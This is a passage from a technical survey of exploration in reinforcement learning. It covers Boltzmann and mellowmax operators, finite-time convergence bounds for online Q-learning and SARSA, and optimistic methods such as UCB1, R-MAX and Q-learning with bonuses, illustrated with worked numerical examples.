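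The price is that the choice probabilities no longer have a simple formula. Analysts need these probabilities if they want to use the recorded data to estimate what another policy would have earned. Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, revive an algorithm from a 2013 thesis that keeps them explicit. It gives each arm a weight of

exp(−N d² / (2σ²))

where d is how far the arm's average falls below the highest one, N is its number of pulls and σ² bounds the noise. Standard Boltzmann exploration has exp(−βd) instead. With σ² = 1/4, a single failure leaves B with a weight of 0.61 against A's 1, so the agent still pulls it 38 per cent of the time. Bian and Jun could not verify the thesis's original proof, and its author agreed that it was unclear. Their own proof gives a stronger result: regret that matches the best possible logarithmic rate, including the constant, and never exceeds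 order √(KT log T).

Another fix keeps the shared temperature but changes the scores. *B3O* (2026), which searches for the maximum of an unknown function, applies Boltzmann sampling to scores that already include a bonus for uncertainty. If β grows fast enough, then with high probability the score of the point sampled at step t is within 1/√t of the best score. This adds at most about 2√T to the regret over T steps, which is negligible compared with the existing bound for the optimistic method.

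### When the temperature stays constant

If β never changes, Q-learning still converges to Q*, but SARSA may have more than one table to converge to.

On average, the SARSA target contains the Boltzmann-weighted mean of the next state's estimates. This mean is not a non-expansion, because it can change by more than any of the estimates do. With β = 1, the mean of 2.4 and 0 is 2.20. If each estimate moves by 0.1, to 2.5 and −0.1, the mean rises by 0.12, to 2.32, because the better action gains probability as well as value. With two actions, the magnification never exceeds about 1.2, so a contraction is still guaranteed for discount factors below 0.83, but not for the larger ones common in practice.

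A task with one state shows what can happen instead. "Stay" pays 0.2 and returns to the same state. "Leave" pays nothing and ends the run. With γ = 0.98, staying forever is worth 0.2/0.02 = 10. If q is the SARSA estimate for staying and β is 1, a fixed point must satisfy

q = 0.2 + 0.98 × q / (1 + exp(−q))

Both q = 0.52 and q = 9.98 solve this equation, and both are stable. At 0.52, the agent leaves on 37 per cent of its visits, so staying is worth little. At 9.98, it almost never leaves, so staying is worth almost 10. Each estimate is correct for the behaviour it produces. A third solution near 3 is unstable and separates the two. If noise is small, an agent whose estimate starts at 0 ends up at the poor solution, and one whose estimate starts at 5 ends up at the good one. When β rises above about 1.5, the poor solution disappears, so an agent that keeps lowering its temperature eventually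 escapes it.

Littman showed in 1996 that the Boltzmann mean is not a non-expansion. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) published what they believed to be the first MDP with two fixed points. It has two states, a discount factor of 0.98 and two action values to learn. At β = 16.55 and a constant step size of 0.1, the SARSA estimates never settled because noise kept moving them between the fixed points. Smaller steps would reduce the jumping but would not remove either fixed point. The problem seems to be uncommon. When Asadi and Littman applied exact updates to 200 randomly generated MDPs, the updates failed to finish within 1,000 rounds on 8 of them, and 3 had more than one fixed point.

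Their alternative is the mellowmax operator. For n values x_1, …, x_n it is

mm(x) = ln[ (1/n) Σ_i exp(ω x_i) ] / ω

Mellowmax approaches the plain average of the action values as ω goes to zero and their maximum as ω goes to infinity. If no value rises by more than D, the sum of exponentials inside mellowmax grows by a factor of at most exp(ωD), so the result rises by at most D. Mellowmax is therefore a non-expansion, and SARSA with mellowmax has exactly one fixed point. To use it on-policy, the agent needs action probabilities under which the average action value equals mm(x), the mellowmax of the values. Asadi and Littman choose the qualifying distribution with the highest entropy, which is a Boltzmann policy whose β differs from state to state. In a taxi task with several passengers, this policy performed about as well as ordinary Boltzmann exploration, while SARSA with epsilon-greedy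 exploration rarely delivered every passenger.

The values at a unique fixed point can still be far from optimal. In the stay-or-leave task, mellowmax gives staying a value of 0.44 when ω = 1 and 7.9 when ω = 16.55, while the optimal value is 10. Dividing by n lowers the target at every step, and these reductions accumulate over a long run. *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* (Gan, Zhang and Tan, 2020) describes a related weakness as oversmoothing and proposes a version of mellowmax that weights actions by their probabilities.

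The target that Pitis derives leaves out the division by n:

V(s) = ln[ Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)) ] / β

This equals the Boltzmann mean plus a bonus for randomness, the policy's entropy divided by β. It has a unique solution for every fixed β when the discount factor is below 1, and the agent can keep the ordinary Boltzmann policy. In the stay-or-leave task, it gives staying a value of 10.00. Pitis also shows that the reward earned under this solution never falls as β rises. But the values include the bonus, so they no longer estimate reward alone.

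Losing the contraction guarantee does not always hurt performance. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that deep Q-networks, which estimate values with neural networks, got higher test scores when their targets used the Boltzmann mean instead of the maximum, regardless of how the agents explored.

The goal may also be to sample at a constant temperature. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) considers an agent that has to pull arms in Boltzmann proportions instead of finding the best one. Such an agent needs no separate exploration, because the target proportions already give every arm regular pulls. But the bound on its errors grows with the inverse temperature β, and its regret is linear in the limit of zero temperature, where the task becomes an ordinary bandit problem.

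Keeping the temperature high can make learning converge when the agent's model of the rewards is wrong. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) studies agents that wrongly assume rewards depend linearly on the context. The best-fitting line for an action then depends on the contexts in which the agent takes that action, and those contexts depend on the current fit. In one simulation, the context was −4 or 1 with equal probability, the average reward was 1/2 for one action and 1/12 for the other in both contexts, and the agent's model forced every line through the origin. Over 2,500 runs of 10,000 steps each, the estimates of LinUCB, a widely used optimistic algorithm, clustered around two different values.

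Guo and Xu prove that a Boltzmann policy with a minimum probability for every action converges if its temperature is high enough. At a high temperature, the choice probabilities barely change when the estimates do, which makes fitting and choosing together a contraction. The policy's limit need not be optimal, and the required temperature can be very high. With two actions, a single context feature of size 1, rewards of at most 1, negligible noise and a minimum probability of 0.1, their condition gives a temperature of 9,600 for an agent that fits its linear estimates by ridge regression (a form of least squares). At that temperature, the choice is practically uniform. For an agent that adjusts its estimates by stochastic gradient descent and keeps them below 1 in size, the condition gives a temperature of about 4, at which an action whose estimated value is higher by 1 is chosen 56 per cent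 of the time.

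## How long does convergence take when the agent learns from its own choices?

A proof that the estimates converge to Q* does not limit how long they take. For example, an error that shrinks like 1/ln n after n steps goes to zero, but it takes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) steps to fall to 0.01. A finite-time bound is more informative because it limits the error after any given number of steps, either on average or with high probability. Until 2025, nearly all such bounds for Q-learning assumed that the agent followed one fixed policy. Online Q-learning, in which the agent picks actions from its own changing estimates, is harder to analyse, and the bounds for it are much weaker.

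### Speed under a fixed policy

Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, assumed that each state-action pair to update is drawn from a fixed distribution, and that the step size at a pair's nth update is 1/n. Let R be the smallest sampling probability of any pair divided by the largest. If the discount factor γ is above 1/2, the largest error after t steps eventually shrinks at least as fast as t^(−R(1−γ)). With γ = 0.9, this rate is t^(−0.1) when all pairs are sampled equally, and t^(−0.001) when the least sampled pair comes up a hundred times less often than the most sampled one.

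Much of this slowness comes from the step sizes. Suppose a single state has one action, which gives zero reward and leads back to the same state, and the estimate starts at 1 when the true value is 0. With γ = 0.9, each target is 0.9 times the current estimate, so an update with step size α multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1α. Step sizes of 1/n and n^(−0.6) both satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem, but the error takes about five billion updates to fall to a tenth with the first and about 310 with the second. With γ = 0.99, these counts rise to roughly 10¹⁰⁰ and 83,000.

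Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003) that the time to convergence can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ) with "linear" step sizes of 1/n, but grows only polynomially with "polynomial" step sizes of n^(−ω), where ω is between 1/2 and 1.

The sharpest bound comes from Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), and Singh, Chandak and colleagues cite it as optimal. Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴e²) updates of each state-action pair, up to logarithmic factors, to bring every estimate within e of its true value. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, this expression equals a million. Halving e quadruples this number, and raising γ to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

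*Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (2026) derives a new finite-time bound for an agent that learns from one unbroken run, but still with a fixed behaviour policy. Successive samples in such a run depend on each other, which adds a term to the bound that vanishes as the step size shrinks.

### Why self-chosen data are harder to analyse

An agent with a fixed policy spends a stable long-run share of its steps on each state-action pair, and the rarest pair limits how fast it learns. If that pair's share is p, an average update with step size α and discount factor γ is only guaranteed to multiply the largest error by 1 − αp(1 − γ). In online Q-learning, these shares change with the estimates, which depend on the same random samples whose noise the proof has to average out.

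Nanda and Chen give an example with two states. In state 0, the agent can stay and receive a reward of 1, or go to state 1 and receive nothing. Every action in state 1 leads back to state 0. If the agent leaves state 0 with probability p, it spends a share p/(1 + p) of its steps in state 1, which is a third for p = 0.5 but only about 0.5 per cent for p = 0.005. Staying is optimal, so the closer the agent's behaviour is to optimal, the less it learns about state 1.

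Szepesvári's bound has the same problem. If the agent's actions become optimal, the long-run shares of the other actions go to zero, so R is zero and the bound no longer shrinks. Szepesvári expected similar rates to hold in this case but did not prove it.

Most later analyses of changing policies assumed that every policy the agent might use would visit every state at least some minimum share of the time. That assumption avoids the problem of exploration. Some papers require it only of the policies the agent actually uses. Nanda and Chen criticise this as circular, because those policies come from the algorithm whose convergence is in question. Their own theorem requires only a communicating MDP.

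Their proof uses a device called the Poisson equation. For each state-action pair y, let h(y) be the total amount by which the expected updates from y onwards exceed their long-run average. If y′ is the next pair, the excess of the current update over that average is

h(y) − E[h(y′)] = ( h(y′) − E[h(y′)] ) + ( h(y) − h(y′) )

The first bracket is a random deviation with mean zero, so it averages out like ordinary noise. The second nearly cancels in a long sum, because the h(y′) subtracted at one step is the h(y) added at the next. The cancellation would be exact if the policy and the estimates never changed. When they change, h changes too, so the proof has to show that small changes in the estimates have only small effects on h.

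Exact epsilon-greedy choice does not have this property. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two actions have estimates of 5.000 and 5.001. If the first estimate rises by 0.002, the probability of picking that action jumps from 5 to 95 per cent. Nanda and Chen therefore study a mixed policy, which picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise uses Boltzmann choice at temperature τ. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the same rise increases the probability only from 49.8 to 50.2 per cent. When the estimates are 1 apart, the mixed policy picks the lower one 5.004 per cent of the time, so it differs noticeably from epsilon-greedy only near ties.

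### A bound on the estimates

Nanda and Chen's main theorem assumes rewards of at most 1 in size, starting estimates of at most 1/(1 − γ) in size, and constant values of α, ε and τ. If Q_k is the table after k steps and α is below 1/c₁, then

E‖Q_k − Q*‖² ≤ 3 ‖Q_0 − Q*‖² (1 − αc₁)^k + c₂α + c₃α² ln⁴(c₄/α)

The term with the power k is the remaining initial error, which shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The term c₂α is noise that a constant step size never averages out. The last term comes mainly from the policy changing with the estimates. Its constant c₃ contains 1/τ², so the bound becomes useless as τ goes to zero and the policy approaches exact epsilon-greedy.

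The speed depends on

c₁ = ½ (ε/m)^r μδ(1 − γ)

where m is the number of actions. The numbers r, δ and μ describe how hard the MDP is to explore. They come from a reference policy that can reach every state from every other, slowed down so that it stays put half the time. In r steps, this slowed policy gets from any state to any other with probability at least δ, and it spends at least a share μ of its time in each state. The agent does not need to follow it.

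The factor (ε/m)^r appears because the agent may need r particular exploratory actions in a row, which is also why an epsilon-greedy agent can wait so long on a chain. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, ε/m is 0.05, so for r = 4 the factor is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, and replace μδ by 1, which is larger than it can be in any task with several states. The part of the bound that comes from the starting error then takes about 22 million steps to halve.

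The printed exponent r should probably be r + 1. The lemma behind it gives r + 1, since the agent needs r actions to reach a state and one more to try the action there. The paper's formula for the number of samples also fits r + 1. With that exponent, the factor is about 0.3 in a million, and the halving takes about 440 million steps.

The number of steps the agent needs to reach an average error of e grows like 1/e², the same rate as under a fixed policy. But the multiplier is far larger because it contains ε/m to the power −(4r + 2), which is about 2.6 × 10²³ in this example.

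These are upper bounds, and Nanda and Chen's own simulation shows that they can be very loose. The simulation has twenty states in a ring. In each state, nine actions leave the agent where it is and give no reward, while the tenth moves it to the next state and gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.99, so the true value of moving is 100 and that of staying is 99. The starting estimates reverse this order, with 90 for moving and 100 for staying. With ε = 0.1, ε/m is 0.01, and r is at least 19 because the agent may have to go almost all the way round the ring. The exploration factor is therefore at most 10⁻³⁸, yet the simulated estimates converged, though more slowly than those of an agent that acted uniformly at random.

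A direct calculation for the ring gives a much milder limit than the general theorem. Whatever the estimates are, the agent spends at least about one step in 170,000 on each state-action pair, because a wrong action delays it but never sends it back. The general theorem must also cover tasks in which one wrong action undoes all progress so far.

### What exploration costs the agent

Nanda and Chen also bound how far the agent's own behaviour falls short of optimal. Let π be the mixed policy that the agent follows at step k. Before squaring and averaging, their result reads

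‖Q^π − Q*‖ ≤ [2γ/(1 − γ)] ‖Q_k − Q*‖ + 2ε/(1 − γ)² + τ ln m/(1 − γ)

The part with ‖Q_k − Q*‖ is the loss from estimation errors, which has the same limit as for a greedy agent. The rest is the loss from exploration, which more data does not reduce. With γ = 0.9, two actions, ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.01, the uniformly random actions add at most 0.2 to the loss, and the Boltzmann choice adds at most 0.07.

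In these bounds, lowering ε slows learning much more than it reduces the reward lost to random actions. With r = 4 and the exponent r + 1, making ε ten times smaller divides the bound on lost reward by 10 and the guaranteed speed of learning by 100,000.

This bound is also loose. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the term for random actions is 20, the largest possible difference between the values of two policies when rewards lie between −1 and 1. In the two-armed problem, an epsilon-greedy agent with this ε and correct estimates loses only 0.045, since its value for arm B is 5.955 instead of 6. The bound by Shani and colleagues, which accounts for how much a single random action can lose, is 0.1.

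Nanda and Chen describe the learning policy as converging to an optimal one, but with constant ε and τ their theorem shows only that its gap from optimal is no larger than the loss caused by exploration. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), which studies tasks where the agent has to reach a target, distinguishes the greedy policy given by the Q-table from the agent's own epsilon-greedy behaviour. With ε fixed, the greedy policy is exactly optimal from some point on, with probability one, but the agent's behaviour never becomes optimal.

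### Regret with fading exploration

For the agent's own behaviour to become optimal, exploration has to fade. In February 2026, Singh, Chandak and colleagues published the first regret bounds for Q-learning of this kind in discounted MDPs, with the standard update rule and no bonus for uncertain actions. They define the regret over N steps as

(1 − γ) Σ [ V*(s_n) − (expected discounted reward from step n onwards) ]

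where the sum runs over the N steps, s_n is the state at step n, and V*(s_n) is the highest value of Q* there. The factor 1 − γ converts a loss over the whole discounted future into a loss per step. For the coin-flipping agent in the two-armed problem, it gives 0.1 × (6 − 5.5) = 0.05 per step, as in the first section.

The proof splits each step's loss into the shortfall the agent's current policy would have if the agent kept it forever, and the difference between that policy's value and the reward the agent goes on to collect as its policy changes. A schedule that changes the policy too abruptly can therefore add to the regret even if it explores the right amount. The bounds hold with high probability for all N at once, so the agent does not need to know in advance how long it will run.

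For Boltzmann exploration, the schedule is

β = b ln(n + n₀)

where n counts all the agent's steps and b and n₀ are constants. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no two estimates differ by more than R_max/(1 − γ). Every action therefore keeps a probability of at least about n^(−κ)/m, where κ = bR_max/(1 − γ). With step sizes that shrink like n^(−(1−κ)) and κ of at most 1/8, the regret is at most of the order of

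N^(1/2 + 4κ) + N^(1 − bg/2)

leaving out logarithms and powers of 1/(1 − γ). Here g is the smallest gap between an optimal and a suboptimal action in any state. The first power of N reflects errors in the estimates, which grow if exploration fades too fast. The second reflects suboptimal actions that the agent keeps taking if exploration fades too slowly.

The two requirements conflict. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, κ equals 10b, so b can be at most 0.0125. If the gap is 0.1, the second exponent is then at least 1 − 0.0125 × 0.1/2, or about 0.9994. A slightly smaller b gives the best compromise, with both exponents at about 0.9994. For a million steps, N^0.9994 is about 991,000. Halving the corresponding loss per step would require multiplying N by a 483-digit number. Even for the largest possible gap with these rewards, the best exponent is 17/18, or about 0.94. Singh, Chandak and colleagues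 note that this fits the poor performance of monotone Boltzmann schedules in bandits.

Their other schedule does not depend on the gap in this way. It uses the same kind of mixed policy as Nanda and Chen, but lets both settings fade:

ε = (n + n₀)^(−(0.1 − q)) and τ = (n + n₀)^(−q)

where q is a small positive number below 0.05. The step sizes shrink like n^(−0.9). The regret is at most of the order of N^(9/10 + 2q)/(1 − γ)³, again up to logarithms, so a small enough q brings the exponent as close to 9/10 as desired.

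The exponent 9/10 comes from balancing two losses. If ε falls like n^(−d), the loss from exploration over N steps is on the order of N^(1−d). If we ignore q, the analysis bounds the loss from estimation errors by about N^(1/2 + 4d). Increasing d lowers the exploration loss but raises the bound on the estimation loss, and the two exponents are equal at d = 1/10. Exploration therefore fades very slowly, with n^(−0.1) still about 0.25 after a million steps.

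| Growth of the regret bound | Value for N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| N^0.9994 (Boltzmann, gap 0.1, γ = 0.9) | 991,000 |
| N^(9/10) (smoothed epsilon-greedy) | 251,000 |
| N^(2/3) (epsilon-greedy in bandits) | 10,000 |
| √N (optimistic methods) | 1,000 |

The table compares only growth rates and omits constant factors. With γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ multiplies the smoothed epsilon-greedy bound by 1,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over N steps can never exceed N, and the bound falls below N only after about 10³⁰ steps, even if every other constant is 1. The theorem proves that average regret goes to zero, but it gives no useful limit on regret over the first million steps.

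The result also covers fewer tasks than its main statement suggests, because an assumption in the appendix requires every state to receive a positive minimum share of the agent's steps under all the policies considered. Nanda and Chen's two-state example violates this assumption, since an agent that always stays never sees state 1. The chain on which a single clock makes exploration fade too fast violates it too. This is why a rate close to n^(−0.1) can be safe under the assumption but too fast on a long chain. Nanda and Chen's theorem covers such chains, but only when exploration never fades.

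### What remains unproved

Neither paper gives a finite-time bound for Q-learning with exact epsilon-greedy exploration, the version that practitioners use most. Nanda and Chen leave this to future work. In their simulation, the algorithm still converged with τ at zero and ε at 0.1, but not with both at zero. Singh, Chandak and colleagues say that they smooth the policy only to make the analysis possible and that the agent behaves much the same without smoothing. The later papers from 2026 don't provide a bound either. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* keeps the behaviour policy fixed, and the reachability paper allows exact epsilon-greedy behaviour but proves convergence without a rate.

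Less is known about how quickly SARSA converges. According to Nanda and Chen, the existing finite-time analyses require that the policy change only slightly when the value estimates change. But SARSA reaches Q* only if its policy can come arbitrarily close to greedy, and a nearly greedy policy is highly sensitive to the estimates whenever two of them are close. These analyses therefore do not show that SARSA converges to Q*.

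It is also unclear how much of the slow rate comes from the proof rather than the problem itself. Singh, Chandak and colleagues ask whether a better proof could lower the exponent from 9/10 to the 2/3 that epsilon-greedy exploration achieves in bandits, or whether MDPs are fundamentally harder for epsilon-greedy. Answering this would take a lower bound, a proof that no analysis can do better. Nanda and Chen point out that the known lower bounds assume the agent can sample any state-action pair at will, which an agent learning from its own choices cannot do.

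## What does optimism achieve that a fading schedule does not?

Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration are undirected: they randomize the agent's choice regardless of how much data it has on each action. An epsilon-greedy agent that has tried one action a million times and another twice is equally likely to pick either when it explores. Directed exploration favours actions with little data. Most directed methods rely on optimism, in which the agent assigns each action the highest value that is still plausible given its data, then takes the action with the highest assigned value. Exploration declines as data accumulate, so the designer sets no exploration rate. On a long chain of states, optimism can reduce the number of episodes before the first reward from about a trillion to about a hundred.

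### An error that corrects itself

The best-known optimistic rule for bandits is UCB1, from the 2002 paper by Auer and colleagues (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound"). The agent pulls every arm once. From then on, it pulls the arm with the highest score, defined as

average reward + √(2 ln t / N)

where N is the number of times it has pulled that arm and t is its total number of pulls. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent pulls others. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, credits the idea to a 1995 paper by Agrawal.

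In the two-armed problem, arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If B's first pull gives 0, a greedy agent never pulls B again. A UCB1 agent pulls A three times, after which the scores (mean reward plus exploration bonus) are 0.5 + 0.96 for A and 0 + 1.67 for B, so the fifth pull goes to B. Even if B's first ten pulls all gave 0, the agent would pull B again once it had pulled A about fifty times.

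As with greedy choice, overestimates correct themselves and only underestimates do lasting damage, but the bonus makes these rare. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any given N, the average is too low by more than the bonus with probability at most t^(−4), and the same limit holds for its being too high. Outside these rare cases, the better arm's score is at least its true mean, and the worse arm's score exceeds its own true mean by at most two bonuses. The agent pulls the worse arm only if that arm's score is at least as high, so with a gap of g between the means

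2 √(2 ln t / N) ≥ g, and therefore N ≤ 8 ln t / g²

The rare cases add fewer than five pulls on average. In the two-armed problem, the resulting bound is about 11,000 pulls of A in the first million, a loss of 1,100. By a rough calculation, the agent makes only about 2,500, a loss of 250, because it mostly avoids A once A's bonus is close to the gap. The epsilon-greedy schedule 1,000/n loses 395 and requires the designer to know the gap.

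### Treating the unknown as the best possible

In an MDP, the agent may have to take an action it already knows well only because it leads towards a distant state it knows nothing about. The optimistic value of that distant state therefore has to propagate back through the Bellman equation to the agent's current state.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gave the first finite-time guarantee for general MDPs. Its algorithm, E³ ("explicit explore or exploit"), builds a model of the task from the agent's experience. A state counts as known once the agent has tried each of its actions often enough to estimate their results accurately. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it computes one plan for collecting reward among the known states and another for reaching an unknown one. If the reward plan's value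 is close to the best possible, the agent follows that plan. Otherwise, it follows the exploration plan, which has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown state because the missing reward must lie outside the known ones.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a discounted E³ agent reaches a state from which it has a policy within e of optimal. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the number of states, 1/e, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and the largest reward. The guarantee applies only from that state onwards, because under discounting the agent cannot make up for early losses. When the agent aims for a high long-run average reward, the bound also depends on how long good policies take to get close to their long-run average. No algorithm can avoid this dependence. If each step has a probability of 0.001 of leading to the only rewarding state, even an agent that fully knows the environment has to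 wait about 1,000 steps on average.

R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one plan. It counts a state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it m times, and it models every unknown pair as leading to an imaginary state that gives the largest possible reward forever. The agent follows the best policy for this model. If that policy is likely to reach an unknown pair, the agent soon learns something new. If not, the model is accurate wherever the agent is likely to go. Apart from small estimation errors, the model can only overestimate the alternatives, so the policy is also nearly optimal in the real task. With S states and A actions, the agent can try unknown pairs at most mSA times before exploration ends.

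Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call algorithms with this kind of guarantee PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". They count the steps at which the agent's policy, from its current state, falls short of optimal by more than e. With probability at least 1 − δ, this count must stay below a polynomial in S, A, 1/e, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). These steps may come at any time, and an agent that remains below optimal forever by no more than e still meets the definition.

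In the two-armed problem, R-MAX with m = 100 pulls each arm 100 times and then settles on the arm with the higher average. In about 1.7 per cent of runs, it settles on A, the worse arm. A larger m makes this less likely but never impossible, and the agent never corrects the mistake because it no longer updates its estimates.

### Optimism without a model

A model needs memory proportional to S²A, because it stores a probability for every possible next state for each state and action. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is ten million numbers, compared with 10,000 for a Q-table.

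The easiest way to make Q-learning optimistic without a model is to start the table at high values and always take the greedy action. Each disappointing result lowers that action's estimate until another action, still overrated, becomes the greedy one. But when results are random, the starting values have to be far above anything the agent could earn. For example, if the greedy agent in the two-armed problem uses step sizes of 1/(n + 1), the starting value counts as one extra pull. If both estimates start at 1, the largest possible payout, the agent still ends up on A in two runs out of three, as it did without optimism. A's estimate approaches 0.5 from above without reaching it, so once B's estimate drops to 0.5, as it does if B's first pull fails, the agent never pulls B again. If both estimates start at 5, B's failures have to outnumber its payouts by nine before the agent stops pulling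 B, which has a probability of (2/3)⁹, or 2.6 per cent.

Even-Dar and Mansour proved in 2001 that this method works in MDPs generally. With high enough starting values, greedy Q-learning converges to a near-optimal policy with high probability. The values it needs can be extreme. To keep an estimate above V after n updates, even if every target is zero, the starting value must be at least

V / [(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ⋯ (1 − α_n)]

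With V = 10, a constant step size of 0.1 and 100 updates, the starting value must be about 376,000, and the agent then needs many more updates to bring the estimate down to a realistic level. With step sizes of 1/n, no starting value is high enough, because the first update replaces it completely.

Strehl and colleagues' own algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, avoids this problem by updating in batches. The estimate for each state-action pair starts at 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value when rewards are at most 1, and stays there until the agent has tried the pair m times. The agent then replaces the estimate with the average of the m targets plus a small bonus e₁, but only if this lowers the estimate by at least e₁. If m is large enough, the bonus outweighs the noise in the average, so the estimates stay above Q* with high probability. Each successful update lowers an estimate by at least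 e₁, and estimates can't go below zero, so a pair can have at most 1/((1 − γ)e₁) successful updates, which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and e₁ = 0.1.

Delayed Q-learning was the first model-free algorithm with a PAC-MDP proof. Up to logarithms, the bound on its number of bad steps grows with SA, while the best earlier bound grew with S²A, but its dependence on accuracy is worse. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* calculates that the guarantee corresponds to regret of order T^(4/5) over T steps, well above the √T of the best model-based methods.

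### Q-learning with a bonus

The same paper proved the first regret bound of order √T for a model-free algorithm without a simulator. The task consists of K episodes of H steps each, so T = KH. There is no discounting, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities may change from one step of the episode to the next, so the table has a separate entry for each state, action and step h. All entries start at H. At its nth visit to an entry, the agent makes the update

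Q_h(s, a) ← (1 − α_n) Q_h(s, a) + α_n [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + b_n ]

where V_{h+1}(s′) is the highest estimate in the next state, or H if that is lower. The step size and the bonus are

α_n = (H + 1)/(H + n) and b_n = c √(H³ ι / n), with ι = ln(SAT/p)

Here c is a constant and p is the probability that the guarantee fails. The agent always takes the greedy action. This rule fails badly in the two-armed problem, but now the estimates include a bonus.

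The step size matters because each estimate is a weighted average of past targets, and the early targets are the least reliable, since they contain next-step values that were still close to their starting level. Step sizes of 1/n weight all past targets equally, so after 1,000 visits the first 500 targets still have half the weight. With step sizes of (H + 1)/(H + n) and H = 10, the first 500 have only 0.05 per cent of the weight, and the last 100 have 68 per cent. Step sizes of 1/√n would give the last 100 targets 96 per cent, which discards old errors even faster but leaves too few targets to average out the noise.

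An error in one target affects all later estimates of the same entry. With the step size (H + 1)/(H + n), the error's weights in those estimates add up to 1 + 1/H. Passing errors back through all H steps of an episode therefore multiplies them by at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is below 2.72. With 1/n, the weights are 1/n, 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Each step would then multiply the bound by a logarithmic factor, so the bound would grow exponentially with H.

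The proof that estimates stay above the true values works backwards from the end of the episode, where nothing remains to be earned and both are zero. Assume the values for step h + 1 have never been too low. The error of an estimate at step h is then a weighted average of three things:

- the overestimates in the next states, which are at least zero
- the noise from the random next states
- the bonuses.

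Each next state contributes at most H of noise, and the squared weights add up to at most 2H/n. By a standard inequality for sums of random deviations, the total noise is therefore below c√(H³ι/n) with high probability. The averaged bonuses are at least that large, so the estimate at step h isn't too low either.

This noise is the difference between the optimal value of the state the agent reached and the average over the states it could have reached. Optimal values don't depend on the agent's policy, so the proof avoids the main difficulty of analysing unmodified online Q-learning and doesn't require the agent to keep visiting every state.

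Because the estimates are never too low, the agent's regret in an episode is at most the amount by which its estimate overstates what its policy will earn. That amount comes mainly from the bonuses along the agent's path, which shrink like 1/√n. For each of the H steps, the bonuses add up to the most when the agent spreads its K visits evenly over all SA pairs, and they then total about √(H³ι) × √(SAK). Summing over the steps gives a regret of order

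√(H⁴SATι)

with probability at least 1 − p. A refined bonus, which uses the observed variance of the next-state values, improves this to √(H³SATι) plus a term that does not grow with T except through logarithms. No algorithm can do better than order √(H²SAT) in the worst case.

A regret bound also yields a near-optimality guarantee. If the agent stops after K episodes and picks one of its K policies at random, that policy's expected shortfall from optimal equals the average regret per episode. With probability at least 2/3, the shortfall is at most three times that average. Finding a policy within e of optimal this way takes on the order of H⁵SA/e² episodes with the simpler bonus and H⁴SA/e² with the refined one.

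### Fifty-eight episodes instead of a million

On the combination lock, the agent has to choose correctly between two actions H times in a row to earn a reward of 1, and epsilon-greedy exploration takes on the order of 2^H episodes. An optimistic agent can start with all estimates at 1 and act greedily. It can use a step size of 1 because nothing in this task is random.

After a wrong action, this agent passes through dead-end states until the episode ends. The last action on its path with an estimate of 1 is followed only by actions with estimates of 0, so the update lowers its estimate to 0, where it stays. The correct actions keep their estimates of 1, because each leads to a state with another correct action or to the reward. Every failed episode therefore permanently removes at least one overestimate. There are H wrong actions and, with one dead-end state at each step after the first,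 2(H − 1) actions in dead ends, so the agent can fail at most 3H − 2 times. For H = 20 that is 58 episodes, compared with about a million for epsilon-greedy, and for H = 40 it is 118, compared with about a trillion.

The regret bound for Q-learning with a bonus is much weaker than this because it also covers random tasks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it guarantees success in half of all episodes only once the number of episodes K reaches 4H⁵SA. The lock has two states per step and two actions, so for H = 20 this is 51 million episodes, more than epsilon-greedy needs. For H = 40 it is 1.6 billion, several hundred times fewer than epsilon-greedy needs, because the bound grows polynomially with H while the one for epsilon-greedy grows exponentially.

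### The best bounds so far

The step size of order H/n makes the agent forget most of its older data. UCB-Advantage, from 2020, recovers that data by splitting each next-state value into a reference value and a small remainder. The reference value eventually stays fixed, so the agent can average it over all past visits, while it averages the remainder over recent visits only. This reduces the regret to √(H²SAT) up to logarithms, but only after about S⁶A⁴H²⁸ steps, which is about 10³⁵ for a small task with ten states, two actions and H = 10.

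A successor reduced the wait to about SAH¹⁰ steps by also tracking a lower bound on each value. Once the upper and lower bounds are close, the agent can fix the reference without waiting for a preset number of visits. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) keeps this shorter wait and reduces the regret by a further logarithmic factor. Its algorithm, Q-EarlySettled-LowCost, also changes its policy only a logarithmic number of times, which helps when each change takes a lot of time or money.

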